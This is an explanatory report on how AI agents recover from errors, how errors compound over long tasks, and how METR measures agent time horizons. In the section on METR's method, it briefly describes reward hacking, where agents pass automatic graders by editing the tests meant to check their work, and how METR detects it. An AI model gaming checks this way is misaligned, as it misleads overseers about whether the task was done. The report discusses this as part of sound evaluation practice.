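Two small Llama models succeeded in 83.54% of the normal runs. When a service did its work but the confirmation got lost, they succeeded in only 46.72% of the eligible pairs. To succeed here, an agent had to complete the task without doing anything twice.

The gap was wider for the newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, which completed 79.20% of the normal runs but, with simple retry code, recovered from only 21.48% of the lost confirmations. When Sah and colleagues instead made the request fail before the service had changed anything, the same models with the same retry code recovered in 78.44% of cases, because sending the request again was safe. They never recovered when the fault occurred halfway through a change, which was possible on four tasks. Code that checked the state of the service before retrying raised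 the recovery rate for these faults to 25.89%, but all the recoveries were on one of the four tasks.

When Sah and colleagues made every service accept idempotency keys, the recovery rate after lost confirmations rose to 97.24%. With the same two models, the rate therefore ranged from 0% to 97%, depending on when the fault occurred and how the services were designed. Readers can learn little about a model from a rate on this benchmark unless both are specified. The benchmark's test set also has only 12 tasks, and running them thousands of times, as Sah and colleagues did, does not make them more varied.

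### Training agents to recover

Models mostly learn from runs that go well, which contain few examples of recovering from errors. A weak model seldom recovers, so it produces few such examples to learn from, and all three teams that tried to fill this gap had to solve that problem.

Li and Cai solve it with hints. Their method, ReflectPO, has the model attempt each task eight times and looks for points where attempts with the same beginning went different ways and earned different rewards. It also looks for loops. A guide model writes a hint about what to reconsider, the system restores the environment to a point after the questionable steps, and the model continues from there. The new actions earn credit according to how far the final reward $\tilde r$ exceeds the reward $r$ of the original attempt:

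$$\hat A = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\tilde r - r}{\sigma}, -1, 1\right),$$

where $\sigma$ puts the differences on a common scale and "clip" limits the result to the range from −1 to 1. The training program deletes the hint before it updates the weights, so the model learns to make the correction unprompted. In one example, a user asks for a spending limit equivalent to 20,000 yuan. The agent sets the limit to 20,000 dollars, then sees the converted amount and changes it to 2,857.14.

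ReflectPO improved recovery only slightly. Compared with Reinforce++, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, it raised the share of repaired steps by 2.49 percentage points and the share of fully repaired runs by 2.70. Task scores rose more, from 39.6 for the untrained model to 41.3 with Reinforce++ and 45.4 with ReflectPO. Nearly half of ReflectPO's advantage over Reinforce++ came from a better way of assigning credit to individual actions, which uses no recovery examples. The trained model also made fewer errors, which may explain much of the improvement.

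Hu and colleagues also used hints, but trained the model to imitate successful recoveries directly. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue from faulty states with increasingly specific hints, kept only the continuations that completed the task, and removed the hints from them. If the model failed even with the most detailed hint, a teacher model got one try. This produced 8,577 training examples from 377 tasks, none of which were test tasks.

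After this training, the model detected 35.2% of its inherited errors, up from 19.9%. It met 16.1% of the weighted requirements, up from 5.0%, but fully completed only 1.9% of the tasks, up from 0.2%. Its improvement on tasks started from scratch was surprisingly large. It completed 24.5% of these tasks on MyPCBench, up from 9.2%, and 34.9% on Odysseys, a set of live web tasks unlike the training environment, up from 24.1%.

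More practice on similar jobs might explain this, so Hu and colleagues trained a second copy on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same workflows. That copy reached only 13.8% on MyPCBench and 28.4% on Odysseys. The comparison is good evidence that examples of recovery teach something that clean runs do not. The benefit may have been larger in fresh runs because the agent can catch a mistake early, before it has spread through several files. Some of the benefit could also come from imitating the teacher model.

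The source of the errors in the training data also matters. Bu and colleagues trained copies of a model on 100,000 examples, of which 10,000 showed a reaction to a mistake. When those 10,000 came from people correcting their own slips, the model recognised 17.2% of inherited errors and completed 11.5% of the tasks. When they came from agents' mistakes, it recognised 26.6% and completed 19.5%. People who demonstrate a task know what they want and mostly make small slips that they spot at once, so their corrections do little to prepare an agent to recover after following a bad plan for ten steps.

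Training on more examples of error recovery does not always improve results. In Bu and colleagues' tests, success on OSWorld peaked at 21.4% when 10% of the examples included reflection on an error. At 30%, success fell to 14.8%, lower than with no such examples. Their final models also sometimes reflected too much, which used up steps.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | Source of the errors | What counts as recovery | Recovery rate |
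|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | Ordinary runs | The error or obstruction is gone | 54.8% desktop, 32.8% web |
| Li and Cai | Ordinary runs | A later corrective step removes the error | 18.7% |
| Bu and colleagues | Replayed failed runs | The whole task is complete | 1.3–33.5% five steps after the mistake |
| Hu and colleagues | The agent's own failed runs | The whole task is complete | 0–25.5% |
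| Sah and colleagues | Planted faults | The task is complete and nothing happened twice | 0–97.2% |

Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from their choice of runs. Duan and colleagues count every error they find, including slips that the agent fixed soon after. Hu and colleagues start from failed runs and define the root cause as the earliest mistake that the agent never undid. The recovery rate for these mistakes on the original attempt is therefore zero by definition, and the benchmark measures how often a second attempt goes better. Both approaches are reasonable, but the ordinary runs are more useful to an operator who wants to know how often an agent will recover on its own.

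Agents recover even less often from hidden errors. In CUA-Recovery, the agent takes over before the mistake has become evident, while many of the errors in ReInBench showed up on the next screen. A planted fault can be easy or nearly impossible to recover from, depending on whether it leaves any sign and whether the agent has a safe way to respond.

Recovery rates also depend on how studies define recovery and count errors. In 172 of the 725 recoveries in ReInBench, the agent showed no sign of having recognised the error. Excluding these would lower the overall rate from about 52% to 39%. Li and Cai instructed their judge to be conservative and accept only deliberate remedies that demonstrably worked, which would exclude many such cases. Their judge also marked each faulty step separately, so ten useless repetitions could count as ten unrepaired errors, whereas Duan and colleagues would record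 one.

Automatic judges also make mistakes. Hu and colleagues compared their judge model with human judges on 80 tasks. They disagreed on five, and in each case the humans accepted a result that the model had rejected. The success rate was 18.8% according to the model and 25.0% according to the humans.

Some benchmarks measure whether repeated tests identify the same recovery action as best, rather than reporting absolute success rates. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, show that this can hide almost total failure. If every action fails, they all tie for best in every test, so the agreement looks perfect. They also prove that two actions with success rates of 90% and 80% produce the same pattern of winners as two with 20% and 10%, for any number of trials, because swapping successes and failures turns one case into the other. Reporting only the winner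 therefore doesn't distinguish a dependable agent from one that usually fails, so Xu and colleagues argue for reporting the success rate as well.

Recovery also depends on model strength, and every agent model in these studies is older than the best of December 2026. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which produced most of the ReInBench traces, date from 2025, and Qwen3-8B was a small model even then. GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are more recent, but newer generations have surpassed them too. The improvement from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 suggests that current models would recover more often on the same desktop tasks. It is hard to guess how much more often, particularly for hidden errors, where even the stronger agents in CUA-Recovery usually continued as if no error had occurred.

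## How errors and recoveries add up over a long task

A recovery rate describes how often an agent recovers from a single error. A long task gives the agent hundreds of chances to make errors, so a small change in how often it errs or recovers can determine whether it usually finishes or usually fails. The basic calculation is simple, but its assumptions are only partly true of real agents.

### Success over many steps

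Suppose that a task takes $n$ steps, the agent gets each step right with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before, and one wrong step ruins the run. The agent then succeeds with probability $p^n$. To find the length at which it succeeds half the time, set $p^n = 0.5$ and take logarithms:

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

An agent with 99% accuracy per step falls to a 50% chance of success at about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy at about 693. The second agent can handle tasks ten times as long, though the two would score almost the same on a short test. When errors are rare, $n_{50}$ is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

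Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. If step accuracy rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the second gain is half the first, but each doubles the length of task the model can manage. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had drawn a far gloomier conclusion from similar assumptions in a 2023 slide deck, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed".

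### Adding recovery

Now let $e$ be the chance of an error at each step and $r$ the share of errors that the agent repairs. A step does lasting damage with probability $e(1-r)$, so the whole run succeeds with probability

$$\big(1 - e(1-r)\big)^n.$$

Take a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 2%, so that the agent makes two errors on average. Without any recovery it succeeds in $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, of runs. If it repairs 55% of its errors, which is close to the rate that Duan and colleagues found on desktop tasks, it succeeds in $0.991^{100}$, or 40%. Higher recovery rates help more than one might expect:

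| Share of errors repaired | Success on 100 steps | Length at which half of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 55% | 40% | 77 steps |
| 80% | 67% | 173 steps |
| 95% | 90% | 693 steps |

Only the product $e(1-r)$ matters in this model. Repairing half of all errors is therefore worth exactly as much as making half as many.

The model assumes that an unrepaired error is always fatal, but agents in Duan and colleagues' data still completed about a fifth of the tasks on which they left an error unrepaired. The model also assumes that a repair restores everything and takes no extra steps. Ignoring the extra steps makes little difference when repairs are short. If each repair takes two steps, success in the 55% example falls by less than a percentage point. But Wang and colleagues point out that when agents get stuck, repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into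 one of eighty. The number of steps in a trace therefore partly reflects the errors themselves, which makes it a poor choice for $n$.

The assumptions that rates are constant and steps are independent are harder to defend. They imply that an agent that has already made ten errors is no more likely to make one on its next step than an agent that has just started.

### When one error makes the next more likely

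Sinha and colleagues tested this with a long task in which language models only had to carry out the steps they were given. The models received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of common five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model didn't need to plan, because the prompt supplied the next word, or to recall anything from training, because the dictionary was in its context. It had to answer without first writing out any reasoning.

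All but the two smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested got the first step right almost every time. But even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have fallen that low until turn 69. The models became less accurate as the run went on, whereas people usually get better at a task with practice.

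The cause might have been the growing context or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone had some effect. The more wrong answers they put in, the further accuracy fell. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training to predict text, since another wrong sum is a likely continuation of a long series of wrong sums. Larger models were less affected by length, but not by errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with over 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but still got worse as the share of errors rose.

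The Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct result, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever came before. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the models worked out each new turn without referring to their old answers. Removing history from the context also helped models that don't reason, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

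The second explanation matters for agents because an agent usually needs its history, for example to track which files it has changed. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on three agent benchmarks, including simulated household tasks and online shopping. AgentRewind deletes an abandoned attempt from the context and leaves only a short note, and part of its benefit may come from removing this influence.

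A rough calculation shows how much such an effect could lower the success rate. In the earlier example, the task had 100 steps, a 2% error rate and 55% recovery. If the error rate tripled to 6% after the first error (a figure invented for this example), even when the agent repaired that error, success would fall from 40% to 24%. Recovery would therefore help much less if errors kept influencing later steps after the agent had repaired the damage. Duan and colleagues found that agents recover more often after an earlier recovery of the same type. This is compatible with such an effect, since an agent can become better at fixing a certain mistake and also more likely to make it.

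Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply and still be right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula above, GPT-5's figure corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. But adding numbers is a long task only because it is repetitive. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements by the research organisation METR, excludes work that many people could easily divide among themselves, and a long sum is work of that kind. Debugging a complex system can't be divided in this way when each repair reveals a new problem.

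### The proposal that agents have a half-life

For real tasks, researchers rarely know how many steps are necessary or how likely each is to go wrong. They can use the time a skilled person needs for the task instead. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which an agent has a given chance of success, usually 50%. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a single number explains how success falls as tasks get longer. An agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has come. This chance is its hazard rate, $\lambda$, and the probability of completing a task of length $t$ is

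$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

where $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, which makes $T_{50}$ the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The proposal makes a prediction that researchers can check. At the 80% horizon, $2^{-T_{80}/T_{50}} = 0.8$, and so

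$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322.$$

The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because an agent that completes one stretch of work 80% of the time completes three in a row about 51% of the time ($0.8^3$). By the same reasoning, the 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon.

A constant hazard rate rules out an agent that gets better or worse at avoiding or repairing errors as it goes along, but it is compatible with good recovery throughout. As the formula with $r$ shows, an agent that repairs a constant 95% of its errors also has a constant hazard rate, only a much lower one. Ord took the good fit as a hint that agents aren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, but that doesn't follow from the shape of the curve.

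METR's measured ratios of 80% to 50% horizons are mostly below a third. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data that Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reports 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios between 0.17 and 0.25. For GPT-5, METR reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. A forum post, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), gives METR's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18.

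The pattern persists in Time Horizon 1.1, METR's larger set of 228 tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, fitted curves of the type METR uses to 20 models on these tasks. For 19 of the models, the slope implies an 80% horizon at most a quarter as long as the 50% horizon. But the ratios for the strongest models are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

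Some of the gap may come from noise in the estimates of how long each task takes a person. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that this noise generally lowers 80% horizons and, for the most capable models, raises 50% horizons. Both effects make the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon too small.

The time a task takes a human also isn't a steady measure of its difficulty for an AI. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, though it rises steadily among shorter and longer ones. With a constant hazard rate, by contrast, an agent that completes 95% of 2-minute tasks should complete only 46% of 30-minute tasks.

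### Whether agents get safer as they go

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which has one more parameter:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}.$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ the shape. The hazard rate is constant if $\kappa = 1$, falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1, and rises if $\kappa$ is above 1. The estimates of $\kappa$ for AI agents clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for people. For this curve, $T_{80}/T_{50} = 0.322^{1/\kappa}$, which gives 0.15 at $\kappa = 0.6$. METR's range of 0.17 to 0.25 corresponds to $\kappa$ between about 0.63 and 0.82.

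A falling hazard rate would be welcome news for long tasks, since an agent that has survived the first hours would become less likely to fail in the next. Ord had already noticed something similar in people. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord's 2025 paper gives the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but squaring the success rate at each doubling gives 0.4%, so the contrast is even greater.)

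For short tasks, however, a Weibull curve with $\kappa$ below 1 predicts more failures than METR's own type of curve does. Its 99% horizon is a twentieth as long, and Ord notes that the data don't show which curve is right. METR publishes no 99% horizons, partly because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Zhao shows that the curves can't establish a falling hazard rate, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard for an agent, with a half-life of 1 hour, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours. The hazard rate never changes within any task. Averaged over both kinds, the agent has a 50% horizon of 2.6 hours and an 80% horizon of 38 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which matches METR's finding. The agent fails most hard tasks longer than an hour, so its successes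 on long tasks come almost entirely from easy ones. Someone who fitted a single curve to these results would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more dependable as it works. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that every curve of METR's type with a ratio of a quarter or less could come from a mixture of tasks with constant hazard rates, and equally from tasks on which the hazard rate rises.

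### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated attempts at the same task provide information that a single attempt can't. Researchers summarise them with two measures. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

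With $p = 0.8$ and $k = 5$, pass@k is 99.97% and pass^k is 33%. Pass@k is the relevant figure if a dependable check can pick out the good attempt, as when a computer verifies a mathematical proof. An agent that handles refunds should be judged by pass^k, because each customer gets the result of a single attempt and the company needs every result to be right.

These formulas hold for a single task and can badly mislead when applied to an average over many tasks. An agent that always succeeds at four fifths of its tasks and never at the rest also averages 80%, but its pass@k and pass^k are both 80% for every $k$. Researchers therefore have to estimate pass^k separately for each task. If an agent succeeds in four of six attempts at a task, 6 of the 15 possible pairs of attempts contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^k for two attempts is 40%.

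Real agents fall between these extremes. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally launches six runs per task. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success in each run, it would succeed in all six runs on 1.6% of these tasks and at least once on 98.4%. The actual figures are at least a third and at most about two thirds, respectively. Zhao reports that Nguyen and Fithian found that all attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases across METR's data, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent.

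An operator can thus gain less from running an agent again than the pass@k formula suggests, because many failures will recur, but the agent is also more consistent on the tasks it can do. Zhao also cites a study from October 2026 in which Merlet Echavarría measured the task length at which agents have a 50% chance of succeeding four times out of four. This length was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard rate would make it 4 times shorter. An agent with a 10-hour horizon would therefore manage tasks of a little over 4 hours at this standard.

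Zhao turned this kind of comparison into a test of whether the hazard rate changes within a task. In a Weibull model, the chance of two successes in two attempts is the single-attempt chance with the exponent doubled. Since

$$2\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{\kappa} = \left(\frac{2^{1/\kappa}\,t}{s}\right)^{\kappa},$$

two successes at length $t$ are exactly as likely as one success at length $2^{1/\kappa}\,t$. This still holds after averaging over easy and hard tasks, provided that the mix is the same at every length. A constant hazard rate gives a factor of 2, a falling one a larger factor and a rising one a smaller factor.

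In METR's data, no model had a 95% interval entirely above 2, so Zhao found no evidence that agents become less likely to fail as they go. The five strongest models in the older data set had intervals entirely below 2, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, to exclude shared technical faults. Zhao could make the same comparison for five strong models in the newer set, and three of them had intervals entirely below 2. But when Zhao left out tasks whose human completion times were estimated rather than measured, none of the ten strongest models had an interval entirely below 2.

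A rising hazard rate would fit self-conditioning, in which errors lead to more errors. But the factor would also be below 2 if difficulty for an AI grows faster than human time. METR's data can't distinguish these two explanations, because each task exists at only one length.

Traces give more direct evidence of when things go wrong. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error that led to failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between that error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. If each run contained one such error, equally likely at every step, the median position would be 50%. The early median could mean that agents are most at risk near the start, when they interpret the assignment and make a plan. It could also arise because Wang and colleagues recorded the earliest relevant error in each run. An agent facing a task beyond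 its ability will tend to go wrong early even if its hazard rate never changes.

Zhao proposes an experiment that could separate the explanations. Agents would attempt the first quarter, the first half and the whole of the same task, several times each, with errors planted in some of the runs. Comparing the versions would show how the chance of failure grows within one task. The planted errors would show how much earlier mistakes add to that growth and how much recovery reduces it.

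## The time horizon: measuring tasks by how long they take people

The data behind the dispute over half-lives come from METR, which collected them to answer the simpler question of how long a task an AI agent can complete. In METR's original paper, published in March 2025, Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues measured this by the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time it takes people, at which an agent has a 50% chance of success.

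METR's plot of these horizons against the models' release dates became one of the best-known charts in AI. Nguyen and Fithian write that the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

### How METR measures a horizon

METR's task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It contains 66 very short tasks, 157 from a broader collection called HCAST, and five from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems with an eight-hour limit. The tasks in the suite take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

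Automatic scoring makes it practical to run hundreds of tasks several times each, but it skews the selection toward tidy ones. METR rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of "messiness", and according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the average task has 3.2 of them and none has more than 8. Agents do worse on the messier tasks, so a suite closer to ordinary office work would probably give shorter horizons.

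Next, METR pays people to attempt the tasks and times them. It recruits them mainly through its staff's professional contacts. They need a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities or more than three years of relevant experience, and they must pass a qualifying task in their field. Typically about four people try each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than the ordinary average does. The geometric mean of one, two and four hours, for example, is two hours. METR has no usable times for 29% of the tasks, usually because too few people succeeded, so it relies on an expert's estimate for those.

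These people get roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent, and just as little background. METR therefore suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time.

METR then connects the model to a harness and tries it on a small separate set of tasks, fixing problems unrelated to the model's ability, such as a badly formatted tool call. After that, it runs each task in the main suite six times independently, with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. The runs should take a day, but the whole evaluation takes at least a week or two because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair.

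An agent can sometimes satisfy the automatic grader without doing the task, for example by editing the test that was supposed to check its program. This is called a reward hack. METR looks for suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual reading. Several people then review the flagged runs and correct the scores where necessary. METR also checks that the agent had a large enough token budget, since an agent that runs out of tokens halfway might have completed the task with more.

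The last step is to fit a curve. Let $t$ be the time a task takes a person and $h$ the agent's 50% horizon. METR assumes that the agent succeeds with probability

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half. The slope $b$ is how much the log-odds of success, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fall each time the task's length doubles. For each agent, METR chooses the $h$ and $b$ that make the agent's actual successes and failures most probable. METR also groups similar tasks into families and gives each task in a family of $n$ the weight $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that one large family doesn't dominate the result.

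Solving the formula for $t$ gives the length of task at which the agent succeeds with any chosen probability $q$:

$$t_q = h \cdot 2^{-\frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

An agent with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling would pass 77% of 1-hour tasks. Those tasks are two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent in the first formula is −1.2. For the 80% horizon, $\ln(0.8/0.2)$ is about 1.39, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31 doublings. The 80% horizon is therefore 2.31 doublings shorter than 4 hours, or about 48 minutes. The agent would still complete 23% of 16-hour tasks, because its success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, both below and above the horizon.

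To see how much the result depends on the particular tasks, METR draws random samples, with repeats allowed, from its task families, tasks and runs, and refits the curve to each sample. The spread of these results gives the 95% confidence interval.

### What a horizon does not mean

A 4-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a person, though people often mistake it for how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go that a person would build up bit by bit. Steinberger left an agent running for about six hours to move a project to the language Zig, but we can't infer from that running time how long a skilled programmer would have needed.

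An agent can also fail some tasks close to its own horizon every time, as the runs of GPT-5 showed, and the differences between fields are far larger. In METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (January 2026), Kwa reported that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but that horizons for tasks that require seeing and operating a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. Kwa put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. On the software benchmark SWE-Lancer, a job's price should roughly follow the hours an engineer needs, but OpenAI found no correlation between the price and whether a model could do the job, and Kwa did not know why.

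Anyone delegating work to an agent also has to consider how much harm a failure would do. Kwa notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. For the agent in the example, the formula puts the 98% horizon at less than three minutes, though a fitted curve is unreliable that far from the middle. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faults in them. If two tasks in a hundred were broken, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's measured 99% horizon would be zero.

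### Why a thousand short problems are not a long task

The time horizon is meant to measure how much work an agent can do in sequence, where later parts depend on earlier ones. METR's rules count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. A mistake in one problem doesn't affect the others, and anyone can redo a failed problem without redoing the rest. The rules treat a search for a few facts in ten million words of text the same way.

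METR's model case is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Suppose an engineer stops a program from crashing and then finds that it prints the wrong totals. The engineer has to remember what the fix changed to work out whether it broke the totals or they were already wrong. A colleague could not have started on the totals earlier, because nobody could see them while the program was crashing.

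Long tasks of this kind give an agent many chances to recover from errors. Recovery is also harder in these tasks than in separate problems, because the agent has to keep track of its own earlier changes.

### From one hour to 27

As of March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon METR had measured, at about an hour. GPT-2, released in 2019, could complete only tasks that take a person seconds. Horizons doubled about every seven months between the two models' releases.

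In January 2026 METR replaced the original 170 tasks with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, in many cases because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors or the task was easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 models again. The table shows some of the 50% horizons, in minutes:

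| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | 95% interval (1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 1.6–7.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170–729 |

Under the revised list of tasks, the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, which made progress look faster. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The old and new estimates used slightly different sets of models, but the comparison still shows that revising the tasks can change the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

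The new suite soon became too easy. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and in March Cotra, who by then worked at METR, called the forecast much too conservative. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models passed almost every task in it. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

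METR needed harder tasks, and in November 2026 it published results on new, longer ones with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on these tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That is roughly 110 days, between the two Time Horizon 1.1 figures. It is clearly shorter than the seven months in the original paper, but it doesn't show that progress sped up further during 2026.

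Results from different task suites are hard to fit to a single trend. The measured time horizon rose from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, close to METR's figure. But it rose only from 12 to 27 hours between February and November 2026, little more than one doubling in nine months. A 3.6-month doubling time would have produced more than a fivefold increase. The most likely reason is that the 12-hour estimate was near the limit of what a saturated suite could measure, where estimates are very imprecise. The new tasks may also be harder than earlier tasks of the same length.

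METR also tested work that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers judged useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. On coding and optimisation tasks, by contrast, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

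A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check each answer immediately, as in coding and mathematics. It may take months to learn whether a research direction was good, so there is no quick reward to train on. The same lack of feedback would make errors harder to notice during a run.

Models are also improving at designing evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends for such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

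### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Long tasks are expensive to build, and paying several professionals to spend days on each costs even more. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR has timed people on five of them and estimated how long the other 26 take. The best models pass nearly all the short tasks, so their horizons depend heavily on these long ones.

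A handful of tasks can strongly affect a model's time horizon, as Alexander Barry shows in METR's March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model might in principle have seen them in training. When Barry left them out, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from the RE-Bench tasks. On four of these, Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86% of its runs, compared with no more than half for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks, and Barry found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at optimisation problems such as those in RE-Bench.

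The human times are uncertain as well. Barry compared different people's times on the same task and concluded that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. Experts' estimates are slightly less accurate, with 80% within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are likely to be exaggerated, because a task can end up among them when someone was slow or an expert guessed too high.

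Nobody can remove the noise from the data, so Barry repeatedly added more, measured how the horizons changed, and extended the trend backwards to estimate what they would be without any noise. For Opus 4.6, this gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% lower than the uncorrected figure. The method is rough, and Barry could not rule out a correction of zero, or one as large as 60%, for the leading models.

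Another weakness of the human times is that METR counts only successful attempts, which lowers the estimates instead. If one person solves a problem in two hours and another gives up after six, METR records two hours, although the second attempt suggests that the task often takes longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post from the end of November, found that taking failed attempts into account raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa had defended leaving them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but agreed that including them would increase the measured task lengths.

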